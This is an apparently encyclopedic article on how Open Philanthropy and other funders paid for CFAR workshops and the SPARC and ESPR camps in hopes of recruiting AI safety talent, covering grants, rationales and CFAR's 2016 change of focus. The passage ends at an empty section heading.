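# Philanthropic Funding of Rationality Programs as a Source of AI Safety Talent

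## The programs, their funders and the documents that record their reasons

From 2015 on, funders concerned about risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) paid for workshops and summer camps that taught general reasoning skills. The funders hoped that some participants would go on to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker behind most of the money, wrote more often about effective altruism (EA) than about AI risk. EA is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good with given resources, and AI risk was one of several causes that people might take up once they had encountered it. Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for funding on public web pages, usually one for each grant, and those pages are the main evidence of what it wanted.

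### The programs

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that runs workshops, mainly for adults. In Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support*, the page for a grant of July 2016, the funder described workshops that help people avoid known cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment), form better mental habits and so make better decisions. By January 2018 the emphasis had moved towards what participants would do with these habits. CFAR now sought to develop "cognitive tools" and bring them to promising people and organizations "focused on solving large and pressing problems", in the words of Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*. (Good Ventures is the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy mostly gave away.)

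The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a two-week program that teaches quantitative and applied reasoning to high school students, many of whom have scored near the top of national or international mathematics competitions. CFAR was long its fiscal sponsor, the legal body that receives a project's money, so several grants in CFAR's name were for SPARC. The program was small when Open Philanthropy first funded it. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (May 2016) gives a 2015 budget of about $90,000 and lists five key people, of whom only Anna Salamon, CFAR's executive director, was paid for the work. At least three of the other four already worked on AI or its risks. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in artificial intelligence at Stanford. Andrew Critch, a cofounder of CFAR, was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research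 Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Paul Christiano, SPARC's program manager and a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, had written about how to keep advanced AI under human control.

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) began as EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot that CFAR planned for the summer of 2016 with 10 instructors and roughly 20 students. A year later it was a two-week workshop for about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*. By 2019 it had separated from CFAR. ESPR's *FAQ* now describes a free ten-day camp for around 30 students, with sessions on subjects such as information theory, cryptography, game theory, judgment under uncertainty and AI. FABRIC, a Prague nonprofit, now organizes the camp with money from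 another funder, Carina Initiatives, according to Borderless' directory entry *The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*.

### The funders

For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked as what its communications director called "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). This is why its pages usually say that it "recommended" a grant, and why most grants have two public pages, one on each organization's site. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 because it had begun to advise many other donors, but outsiders still took it to be Good Ventures under another name. Its grants to CFAR, SPARC and ESPR described below all predate the change. By the time of the renaming, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).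 The grants to these three programs come to about a quarter of one percent of that.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, was the first to fund these programs. In 2015 it made a three-year grant to SPARC, worth about $30,000 in each of 2016 and 2017. Also in 2015, it recommended $111,757 for CFAR to hold a workshop for 45 promising AI students, according to a secondary chronology, Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

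The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is part of EA Funds, which pools money from many donors. A small team of fund managers chooses grants meant to improve the long-run future. The fund is small compared with Open Philanthropy. Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports spending of $1.4 million in 2020. The fund made two recommendations for CFAR in 2019.

After Open Philanthropy withdrew from CFAR, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant of $1,207,000 to CFAR from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund organizes grant recommendations for a few wealthy donors, and it made this one in the first half of 2021. Its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) states that some of the listed grants might fall through for practical reasons, so this one may not have been paid. The same list includes a further $1,055,000 to CFAR on behalf of LessWrong, an online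 forum about rationality. That money passed through CFAR because CFAR was LessWrong's legal home, so it should not count as support for CFAR's workshops.

These funders were connected. Open Philanthropy supported FLI in 2015 and 2016, and in 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for at least $1 million. Support for CFAR from several of them is therefore weaker evidence of its merit than support from the same number of unconnected funders would be.

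### The argument from talent

The project summary for FLI's grant to SPARC, which Open Philanthropy reproduced in a footnote, is an early and unusually direct statement of why a summer camp might matter to AI safety. The applicants held that AI's effect on society depends on what sort of people do the research as well as on the state of the technology. They therefore wanted the next generation of AI researchers to consist of "thoughtful, intelligent, safety-conscious individuals". One way to get them, they said, was to teach extraordinarily gifted teenagers about AI, correcting their own biases, and choosing a career that does a lot of good, with AI safety research as a leading option.

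The general argument starts with a field that is short of able people. A program selects such people and brings them together for days or weeks with instructors who know the field or related ones. Participants leave with ideas and acquaintances who can later point them to a research question or a job, and some then change their career plans. Open Philanthropy described CFAR's workshops in nearly these terms in 2016, but its goal was broader than AI safety. It would also welcome participants who went to work for EA organizations or became scientists or entrepreneurs.

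A program can satisfy its funder even if very few participants change their career plans. If a program has *n* participants, a share *p* of them enter the field, and a share *q* of those would not have entered it otherwise, the field gains *n* × *p* × *q* people. The EuroSPARC pilot had a budget of $120,000 for roughly 20 students, or about $6,000 each. If one student took up AI safety because of the camp, the funder would have paid $120,000 for one new career, and the other nineteen would still have received a free course in reasoning. A program can therefore accurately describe itself to nearly all its participants as a course in reasoning, even if its funder justifies the grant by the one or two who enter AI safety because of it.

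*q* is the hardest of these quantities to know. Able young mathematicians with an interest in reasoning are the people most likely to contribute to AI safety, and for the same reason they are among the most likely to find it on their own. Careful selection may therefore raise *p* while lowering *q*, and one cannot separate the two effects from a list of successful alumni.

Besides recruiting people, a program might improve participants' reasoning, so that they do better work on whatever problem they had already chosen. It might also spread shared norms of reasoning, such as saying how confident one is or what evidence would change one's mind, which could help a young field settle its disagreements. Each of these effects requires different evidence. To show a gain in skill, one would test participants' judgment before and after a workshop and compare them with similar people who did not attend.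 To show recruitment, one would look at alumni's careers and ask what they would have done otherwise. Norms belong more to a community than to its individual members, and it is unclear how to measure them.

If these programs produce AI safety talent mainly through recruitment, a mediocre curriculum should serve a funder nearly as well as an excellent one, provided the students are excellent. If they do so mainly by teaching skills, a student's peers matter much less. Open Philanthropy leaned towards recruitment. Good Ventures records that in 2018 Open Philanthropy proposed to judge CFAR primarily on evidence of improved careers.

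### How to read a grant page

A grant page is usually a summary of the decision-maker's reasoning written by someone else. Under the standard process described in Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, the communications team drafts the text, and the grant investigator (the staff member who examined the case for the grant) reviews and approves it, sometimes after edits. The investigator may then send it to the grantee, who sometimes suggests corrections.

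Notices at the top of the pages confirm this. The 2016 page on CFAR has a notice that the investigator did not write it. Open Philanthropy put similar notices on its pages for SPARC in 2018, ESPR in 2019 and CFAR in 2020, stating that the investigators had reviewed the text but not written it. Staff of the grantee or its fiscal sponsor also read each of the four pages before publication. The 2016 page still includes sharp remarks about CFAR's management, which CFAR's staff had seen.

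Open Philanthropy's program officers had previously written a single document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it in public. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organization, announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016) that other staff now wrote the public version separately and that Open Philanthropy would no longer write in detail about every grant. He cited a "rapidly growing gap" between the reasons his staff had for their beliefs and the reasons they could share efficiently. Two blog posts on AI risk, for example, had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only an outline. He also named AI risk as a subject on which careless publicity could do harm, since some readers would think the funder alarmist and others would think it infatuated with technology.

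A grant page that doesn't mention AI is therefore poor evidence that AI played no part in the decision. A stated reason is more trustworthy, because the investigator approved it and the grantee often had a chance to object. The brevity of a page means little either way. Open Philanthropy explained in *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* that it sometimes wrote little to save staff time, and sometimes because a grantee was uncomfortable with what the funder wanted to share.

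The two sites sometimes differ, so single phrases should also be read with caution. Open Philanthropy's page on the May 2016 SPARC grant mentions the hope that students will become aware of risks from advanced AI, while Good Ventures' shorter *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* omits it. For the CFAR grant two months later, Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* includes CFAR's interest in a talent pipeline for AI risk but omits the sentence in which Open Philanthropy called connection to effective altruism its primary interest. Someone who read only the Good Ventures pages would conclude that AI was central to the CFAR grant and irrelevant to the SPARC grant, but the fuller pages support neither conclusion. The wording still differed in 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* links the camp to "effective altruism and longtermism",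 longtermism being the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. Open Philanthropy's page of the same title has "global catastrophic risk reduction" in place of "longtermism".

Grant pages also had their own readers. Karnofsky wanted to give other philanthropists food for thought, and Open Philanthropy wrote about the 2016 CFAR grant partly because many of its supporters knew the organization. Participants and their parents would be more likely to read a program's own website. EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality* quotes ESPR's description of itself as a workshop for mathematically talented students "with a desire to understand themselves and the world". CFAR addressed individual donors in an annual review and fundraising appeal on LessWrong. All of these documents were public, but a sixteen-year-old choosing a summer camp has little reason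 to consult a foundation's database, so it still matters what each document's usual readers could learn from it.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy's database lists seven grants to CFAR, including those CFAR received for SPARC and ESPR. Three more grants went directly to the camps. Most of the award months come from the foundation's pages, such as Good Ventures' *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality*, *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2020)* and *SPARC — General Support*. The exception is ESPR's $510,000 grant, which appears in Open Philanthropy's database between two entries titled July 2019. The table lists these ten grants alongside those from FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

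| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | CFAR | $111,757 (recommended) |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | SPARC | about $30,000 a year |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | SPARC (through CFAR) | $304,000 |
| July 2016 | Open Philanthropy | CFAR | $1,035,000 |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | ESPR (through CFAR) | $340,000 |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | CFAR | $1,000,000 |
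| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | SPARC (through CFAR) | $560,000 |
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy | ESPR | $510,000 |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | CFAR | $375,000 |
| First half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | CFAR | $1,207,000 (recommended) |
| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ESPR | $4,715,000 |
| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | SPARC (through CFAR) | $700,000 |
| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | SPARC | $180,000 |

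Open Philanthropy's ten grants total about $9.7 million. Nearly half of that was a single grant to ESPR in May 2022, which also paid for a residency program for alumni in London, according to Good Ventures' *European Summer Program on Rationality — General Support (2022)*. The grant is easy to overlook because the EA Forum's entry on ESPR lists the program's total from Open Philanthropy as $510,000 as of July 2022. Despite its prominence, CFAR received only about a quarter of the money, $2.4 million in three general grants. The rest went to the two programs for mathematically gifted students, most of them still in their teens.

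## Open Philanthropy's grants to CFAR, 2016 to 2020

Open Philanthropy made three grants for CFAR's general support, in July 2016, 2018 and 2020. It explained the first at length and the other two in a few paragraphs each, so most of the evidence about its reasons dates from 2016.

### The reasons for the first grant

Open Philanthropy said it was interested in CFAR primarily because it believed that CFAR's workshops introduced people to the effective altruism community or strengthened their connections with it. It added that CFAR was particularly interested in growing the talent pipeline for work on risks from advanced AI. This first mention of the pipeline presents it as CFAR's own goal and, read alone, could suggest that Open Philanthropy was indifferent to it.

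Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it thought CFAR's values and goals were broadly in line with its own. It also believed that CFAR had already had some success in attracting and cultivating talented people for causes that effective altruists favor, "particularly potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", which it noted was one of its own focus areas. It thought more pipeline-building of this kind would be valuable. CFAR was also short of money and believed that more would help it deal with its organizational weaknesses. Open Philanthropy hoped the grant would make CFAR better run and more professional.

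Open Philanthropy funded CFAR partly for AI safety talent. AI risk was the only cause the funder named when it described CFAR's record, but the career changes it hoped for were not limited to AI safety.

Open Philanthropy's classification of the grant weakly supports this broader reading. In April 2016, Karnofsky (2016), in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, named AI risk as a major priority for the year. He listed grants to grow the effective altruism community as a separate possibility, and a change from Open Philanthropy's earlier position. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky counted $1.4 million for SPARC and CFAR under effective altruism, and the grants to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, under AI risk. However, the primary investigator for the CFAR grant was Nick Beckstead, the program officer who was to lead the effective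 altruism grants. He also put significant time into AI risk that year, so he could easily have had both purposes in mind.

Open Philanthropy has also since changed how it classifies the 2016 grant. Its database now lists all seven grants to CFAR under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", a heading that sounds much closer to AI risk than the one Karnofsky used.

Good Ventures' shorter account of Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant also emphasizes AI. It omits the primary interest and describes AI risk as a focus area of the funder in the same sentence that mentions CFAR's interest in AI talent. It also leaves out the reservations and the list of milestones. It does state that the grant was one of a small number for organizations within the effective altruism community, so a careful reader could still have worked out the broader purpose. Good Ventures may have just wanted a shorter text,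 and nothing suggests that it changed the emphasis deliberately.

Open Philanthropy wrote little about better reasoning, which is what CFAR taught, in its case for the grant. It hoped to see alumni who credited CFAR with some of their decision-making, planning or success, but it cited no evidence that participants reasoned better after a workshop and did not ask CFAR to produce any. It could therefore have judged the grant a success without learning whether the workshops improved anyone's judgment. Open Philanthropy may still have seen value in the curriculum, since people may well join a community because they find its methods useful.

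### How CFAR planned to spend the money

The $1,035,000 consisted of $915,000 for workshops and organizational improvements and $120,000 for EuroSPARC. CFAR planned to spend the two-year grant roughly as follows.

| Use | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational improvements | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Scholarships for CFAR workshops | $100,000 | none |
| EuroSPARC 2016 | $120,000 | none |
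| Half the salary and benefits of a new staff member | $47,500 | $47,500 |
| Total | $627,500 | $407,500 |

About 70 percent of the money was for organizational improvements. CFAR wanted to raise salaries, hire an executive assistant and someone to run operations, and pay outside firms to do its accounting. The new staff member in the last line would split their time between CFAR's operations and SPARC's logistics, and Open Philanthropy's earlier grant to SPARC would cover the other half of the salary.

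Only the $100,000 for scholarships directly paid for particular people to attend workshops. CFAR described the intended recipients as "promising effective altruists and similar folk" when it announced the grant. Many of them would already have known about effective altruism, so a workshop was more likely to strengthen their connection to the movement than to create it.

The organizational money may also have affected who attended. In *Metrics and Milestones*, a document from its grant proposal, CFAR wrote that without the grant it would expand the workshops, and senior staff would spend significant time selling seats to raise revenue. An organization that depends on fees has to consider whether applicants can pay, but a large grant lets it give more weight to what they might go on to do, which is what interested Open Philanthropy. Neither party made this argument explicitly, but they agreed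 to use some of the money to reduce the time that senior staff spent on sales.

Open Philanthropy also considered what would happen if it gave nothing. It thought that other donors were unlikely to pay for organizational improvements on this scale, and that EuroSPARC was unlikely to go ahead that year. CFAR's fundraiser in the winter of 2015 had gone relatively poorly and left it with very small reserves. These are good reasons to think the grant made a difference to CFAR, but they don't show whether CFAR influenced anyone's career. Open Philanthropy relied on three examples for that.

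### The three examples of success

The first was the Future of Life Institute. Conversations with CFAR, and comments by Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, suggested to Open Philanthropy that CFAR's workshops had played a significant role in the institute's founding. If so, the effect was large, because the institute went on to distribute money for AI safety research. Tegmark was well placed to know what had influenced him, but he was not disinterested, because his institute had funded CFAR and SPARC the year before. The other evidence came from CFAR itself.

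The second example was the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which CFAR ran in 2015 and which appeared to have recruited researchers for MIRI. It is the clearest case of a pipeline into AI safety, but it is weaker evidence about CFAR's ordinary workshops because it was designed for people who might work on MIRI's research.

The third example was Wave, a startup that reduces the fees people pay to send money abroad. Wave had nothing to do with AI, so its inclusion is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's interest was wider than AI safety. Wave's founder described CFAR as influential in the company's success, rather than in leading him to a new cause, which makes this the example closest to a claim about skill.

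Open Philanthropy wrote only that the three cases "plausibly demonstrate" the effect it had in mind. Three successes, two of them based on the accounts of people involved, can show that a program sometimes works, but not how often. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people had attended without changing their plans.

### Weak management and missing expertise

The funder's main reservation was about CFAR's management and operations, which it thought fell below the standard it normally expected of grantees. It had seen only limited improvement over the previous two years, except possibly in the fellows program. CFAR seems to have accepted much of this criticism. In its announcement, it described replacing makeshift accounting systems and clarifying staff roles, and admitted that it should probably have done some of this work earlier.

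Open Philanthropy's second reservation was that CFAR might mainly attract people without experience in AI or machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data). It wanted more people with that experience to work on AI risk, and it was highly uncertain how valuable people without it would be.

This doubt matters for the talent argument because it concerns the kinds of people entering the field. A workshop might persuade many able people to care about AI risk and still leave the field short of people who could build and test AI systems. The doubt also shows that Open Philanthropy had thought in some detail about what AI safety needed, since a funder interested only in the size of the effective altruism community would have had little reason to worry about machine learning.

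### What a recruit to MIRI was worth

One of the three examples became a much weaker reason for the CFAR grant after Open Philanthropy had decided to make the grant. At the time of the decision, Open Philanthropy found the value of additional researchers at MIRI hard to assess and guessed that it might be quite high. It then completed an evaluation of MIRI. By the time it published its reasons for the grant, after EuroSPARC had taken place, it had a "substantially lower estimate" of the value of recruiting for MIRI, though it was still quite unsure.

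The evaluation led to a $500,000 grant to MIRI in August 2016, a month after the CFAR award, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its most noteworthy recent papers and results, preferably by newer staff, because it hoped to learn whether one more researcher at MIRI would make a valuable contribution. The value of a CFAR recruit to MIRI depends on almost the same question.

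Four technical advisors and eight outside academics took part in the reviews. Two of the advisors, Christiano and Steinhardt, also helped run SPARC. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarized the total output as comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. All of the work belonged to Agent Foundations, a highly theoretical research program on how to design reliable reasoning systems. The advisors strongly agreed that this program was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the dominant method in machine learning, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

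Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. If Open Philanthropy would not pay for those researchers, it could hardly place a high value on finding them. It also noted that the staff of MIRI, where CFAR's best-documented recruits had gone, had very little hands-on experience with machine learning. This was the gap in expertise that Open Philanthropy wanted to fill.

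The verdict was open to doubt. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had far more time to discuss the work. Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. Open Philanthropy called its view of the program's potential particularly tentative.

The lower estimate also applied to only one employer, not to AI safety talent in general. The earlier formula, *n* × *p* × *q*, counts the people who enter a field because of a program. To value them, a funder must also multiply by *v*, the value of each person's later work. In its evaluation, Open Philanthropy reduced *v* for recruits to MIRI. In the same document, it called increasing the total supply of researchers "quite valuable" and gave this as a reason to fund MIRI at all. It thought MIRI mostly did not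 draw people away from places where they would do more good.

The low estimate also did not guide spending for long. In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3,750,000 over three years, an annual rate two and a half times the 2016 grant. A further grant of $2,652,500, which Good Ventures also lists, supported plans that included a summer fellows program and workshops for computer scientists. By then Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for recruitment through MIRI itself. It did not say on its later pages about CFAR whether it had also revised its estimate of what CFAR's recruits to MIRI were worth.

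### Milestones and follow-up questions

By the end of the first year, Open Philanthropy hoped to see a substantially more effective organization. It also hoped to see alumni doing highly impactful work and crediting CFAR with some part in it. To decide on renewal, it planned to check whether CFAR had reached several milestones that CFAR had set for itself:

- publishing metrics of its impact, especially on significant changes in alumni's plans;
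- improving its accounting and financial reports;
- sending quarterly updates to supporters and quarterly financial reports to its board, and putting annual reviews and plans on its website;
- improving its fundraising, for example through a better donor database and closer contact with major donors.

If CFAR improved in these ways, the funder would probably renew the grant and would consider paying for an expansion. It might also continue its support if CFAR unexpectedly achieved something of high impact.

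CFAR's own list of milestones was longer and had deadlines. Within six months, for instance, CFAR planned to be able to produce financial reports no more than a month out of date. Within a year, it planned to give every employee a clear role and automate much of the work of handling participants, including making their name badges. It aimed to reach all the milestones and expected to reach 80 percent of them. Without the grant, it expected to reach about 15 percent in the same time.

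Any small nonprofit might promise most of these things. The metrics are more revealing, because CFAR had to state what it was trying to achieve. It described its mission as "pointing competent people at important problems" and increasing those people's skills. It proposed to measure the first partly through the changes of plan that participants reported after workshops, and the second through its programs' effect on their personal effectiveness. It would also track participants' satisfaction, its reputation among alumni and donors, and the staff hours each workshop required.

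CFAR had offered to measure both halves of its mission, but when Open Philanthropy summarized the milestones, it singled out the changes of plan and did not mention personal effectiveness. Even personal effectiveness differs from good reasoning, since a person can become more productive while remaining just as overconfident.

The follow-up questions have the same emphasis. Open Philanthropy listed ten, in six groups:

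- Had CFAR effectively documented the changes of plan attributable to it, how many were there, and which mattered most?
- How impressive were the people who received scholarships, and how likely would they have been to attend without them?
- Did EuroSPARC attract good students, did they enjoy it, and did SPARC's instructors think it a success?
- Did the fellows program and CFAR's other efforts on AI risk lead to new hires at MIRI?
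- Did groups working on AI risk report new staff or donors whom CFAR had influenced?

None of these questions is about whether participants reasoned better. Two are explicitly about AI risk, and the last of them covers donors as well as researchers, so Open Philanthropy was also interested in whether CFAR brought money into the field. Only the question about scholarships is directly about what would have happened otherwise, and it concerns workshop attendance. Nobody proposed a comparison with similar people who had not attended, which would be needed to estimate *q* with any confidence.

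 (The first item in the list combines two of the funder's six groups.)

### The renewal of 2018

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended that Good Ventures give CFAR another $1,000,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy reported that CFAR had largely met its milestones for organizational improvement, and said it would therefore judge the new grant mainly on whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programs led to improved careers.

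Open Philanthropy's primary interest was still CFAR's connection with effective altruism, but it now explained that it hoped this connection would lead people with outstanding potential to pursue "more impactful career trajectories". It referred to effective altruism's "way of thinking" as well as its community, so participants who adopted the ideas without joining a group would count too. It described CFAR's interest in AI talent in the same words as before, even though CFAR had announced a new focus on AI safety in December 2016.

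The test therefore applied to careers in general. A graduate who left a bank to work on pandemic preparedness would have met it, as would one who joined an AI laboratory's safety team. In practice, CFAR's interests made graduates most likely to go into AI safety, and Open Philanthropy knew this when it renewed the grant.

The test was hard to apply for three reasons. Open Philanthropy did not say how many career changes would be enough. It also did not define "adequate evidence", so CFAR could not know whether alumni's own reports would be enough or whether it had to show what alumni would have done otherwise. Finally, because the test was about evidence, CFAR could fail it despite having a large effect if it kept poor records or its effects were hard to trace. This was a real possibility, since Open Philanthropy had complained about CFAR's record-keeping.

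The renewal was also less generous than the 2016 page had suggested. Open Philanthropy had written that it would consider helping CFAR expand if the milestones went well, but annual funding rose only slightly, from about $457,500 (excluding EuroSPARC) to $500,000.

Open Philanthropy also did not publish answers to most of its follow-up questions with the renewal. Karnofsky had expected to have substantive updates on the effective altruism grantees' progress and the funds' impact within about a year. The renewal page has only one sentence on CFAR's progress, which is about organizational milestones, and it gives no count of changed plans or new hires.

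By 2018, the two websites' accounts were almost the same. Good Ventures now included the primary interest it had left out in 2016, along with the new test, and added that the grant was part of Open Philanthropy's work on growing and empowering the effective altruism community. Readers of either account would have learned that effective altruism came first and that CFAR itself cared particularly about AI.

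### The exit grant of 2020

Open Philanthropy called its third grant, for $375,000, an "exit grant" that would give CFAR about one year of operating support. Claire Zabel had replaced Beckstead as the investigator.

Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its support. It repeated its 2018 rationale, saying it was still interested in the workshops primarily because they connected people with effective altruism, and still hoped that better careers would follow. It did not mention the test it had set two years earlier, and it does not appear to have published an assessment against that test elsewhere. A survey it began in early 2020 asked people about CFAR and many other organizations, but Open Philanthropy shared those results for general information and announced no grantmaking decisions with them.

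Dissatisfaction with CFAR's evidence would explain the exit well, because the 2018 grant was for two years and a verdict on that evidence was due just as Open Philanthropy left. But funders also leave for reasons that have little to do with a grantee's results. Open Philanthropy also made a $150,000 exit grant to Future of Research, a nonprofit that tries to improve how science works. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research — Exit Grant* reproduces Open Philanthropy's explanation that it had focused less on science policy than it had expected and was in no position to evaluate the group properly. Open Philanthropy did not publish an explanation of either kind for its exit from CFAR.

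Open Philanthropy stopped funding CFAR's general budget, which paid for the adult workshops, but a general loss of interest in the rationality community is a less likely explanation. Two months after the exit grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 for LessWrong, according to Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support*. It was still funding SPARC through CFAR in 2022.

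## What CFAR told participants and donors about AI safety

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that CFAR particularly wanted to bring more people into work on AI risk. CFAR's early website gave little sign of this. CFAR taught a class or two on AI safety at its first camps in 2012, left the subject out of its official material for about four years, and announced it as a focus in December 2016. Anna Salamon, who was executive director when Open Philanthropy made its first grants, has since described what she was trying to do between 2012 and 2016, and parts of her account would probably have surprised participants at the time.

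### The years before the announcement

CFAR began as a project of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, which planned to spin off an organization to teach rationality and write exercises for local clubs, schools, colleges and bootcamps. According to Salamon, the founders at first hoped to improve the reasoning of hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, tried to write a lesson on sunk costs (money or effort already spent, which should not affect a decision) that a person with little training could read aloud to a club.

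By the time of the 2012 "minicamps", Salamon and her colleagues had mostly given up on this and turned to people who were unusually easy to teach, because they would pay for a workshop and practice what they learned. CFAR was still legally part of MIRI. MIRI hosted the minicamps and AI safety was on the timetable, so participants almost certainly noticed the connection.

CFAR then dropped AI safety from its official material. On its early website, it described how cognitive biases lead people of every level of education into error, and promised to turn research on these biases into exercises for "adults and exceptional youth" and to run randomized trials of the training's long-term effects. CFAR told potential donors that it was building a community of "tens of thousands" of students, entrepreneurs, researchers, programmers and philanthropists, and that their gifts would help young people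 make better decisions for themselves and for society's "economic, political and technological future". Readers who knew the founders might have taken "technological" as a reference to AI, but few others would have.

In her statement of CFAR's founding principles, Salamon named three qualities that it wanted in its community: competence, accurate beliefs, and "do-gooding", by which she meant a readiness to start or join projects that might help the world. CFAR never claimed to care only about reasoning, but it did not say that some of its leaders already had a particular project in mind.

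Some supporters thought CFAR had a much broader purpose than Salamon says it had. A donor to the 2015 fundraiser gave $100 for the second time and wrote, "Let's raise that sanity waterline!" The "sanity waterline" is the general standard of reasoning in a population. Salamon has since said that CFAR aimed to help fairly small groups and not millions of people, though she conceded that the website's mention of "tens of thousands" was some evidence against this.

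### The announcement of December 2016

Salamon (2016) told LessWrong readers in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, posted on 3 December 2016, that CFAR cared a lot about AI safety in particular. She thought progress in AI safety was "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" (how well people form beliefs together) than by the number of people who endorsed the cause. CFAR would therefore try to improve individual and group thinking among the fairly small number of people working on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

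She named three groups that CFAR would concentrate on:

- graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem and wanted to think better;
- students and others connected with effective altruism who were looking for careers in which they could do the most good;
- "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how good thinking operates, even on subjects as confusing as AI safety.

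This differs sharply from the early website. The subject was still reasoning, but the audience had narrowed from a broad community to people chosen for their relevance to one kind of problem, which CFAR now named. The second group also closely matches Open Philanthropy's primary interest.

Open Philanthropy recommended its grant in July, five months before CFAR announced its new focus, so it already knew of CFAR's interest in AI talent. It is less certain that the public could have learned of this interest from Open Philanthropy before CFAR's announcement, because Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant only some time after that summer's EuroSPARC.

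CFAR kept running its general workshops. When a reader hoped that someone else would take them over if CFAR gave them up, CFAR replied that it would continue them "at least for now", with less direct focus but probably about as much development work. It explained that it valued an independent community of people interested in rationality and still depended on workshop fees for part of its budget. The fees were an awkward reason, because some people who came for a general course were helping to pay for an organization with a more specific priority.

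### "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk"

Many readers concluded that CFAR had become an AI safety group. One of them misread the title of the announcement as "CFAR's new focus: AI safety", and learned of the mistake only from another reader's comment. Salamon had encouraged this reading. After talking to visitors at an open house, she added a note to the post, beginning with the statement that CFAR's aim was "explicitly AI Safety". When a reader objected to the framing, she deleted the note and copied its text into the comments.

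Two weeks after the announcement, Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, asked others to accept or reject the claim that CFAR had been cause-neutral (not committed in advance to any one problem) and had now revised its mission to focus partly on AI safety. Salamon replied that she wanted a "wrong question button", because the claim pushed people to argue over whether it was true before they had asked what it meant or whether there was a third possibility. Her own formula for CFAR's purpose was "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and she called this "totally different". She admitted that she had not yet found a clear way to say what she meant, and asked for help.

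The two halves of the formula can be reconciled. A government might fund pure mathematics because it has often proved useful, and still want mathematicians to pursue it without regard to its uses, since that is how the useful results arise. Salamon seems to have thought of rationality this way. Existential risk was the reason for CFAR to exist, but CFAR would help with it only if its staff tried to find out how good thinking works, rather than starting from the conclusions they wanted participants to reach.

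The deleted note supports this interpretation. In it, Salamon wrote that CFAR still needed an art of rationality and a community to sustain it, so CFAR would run some exploratory workshops without "backchaining" them from AI safety, that is, without planning them backwards from that goal. She thought this kind of play helped to generate a full art of rationality.

CFAR's slogan for the new approach, "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", had the same purpose. Under this approach, CFAR would help people judge for themselves how dangerous AI is instead of spreading the message that it is dangerous. The Brier score measures the error of a forecast, and one commenter pointed out that boosting it would therefore mean forecasting worse. Another commenter compared the approach to giving people a footstool so that they can see over a wall, instead of telling them what is on the other side.

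On this view, a participant who learned to reason well and then decided that AI risk was unimportant would still be a success for the workshop, though they would be a failure for a recruitment program. The difference is real, but outsiders would have found it hard to tell which kind of program CFAR was running. The changes of plan that CFAR had offered to count would look much the same whether it had improved participants' judgment or persuaded them to adopt its own.

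The formula also doesn't settle which aim should take priority when the two compete for the same place in a workshop. In a second post on 12 December, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon (2016) argued that if AI safety was the aim, CFAR had to look for people who would do more for AI safety if they had better rationality skills and who would also be able to train those skills with CFAR. An excellent student of reasoning with no connection to AI might therefore lose a place to someone at an AI laboratory, even if both would learn the same things.

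### The objections

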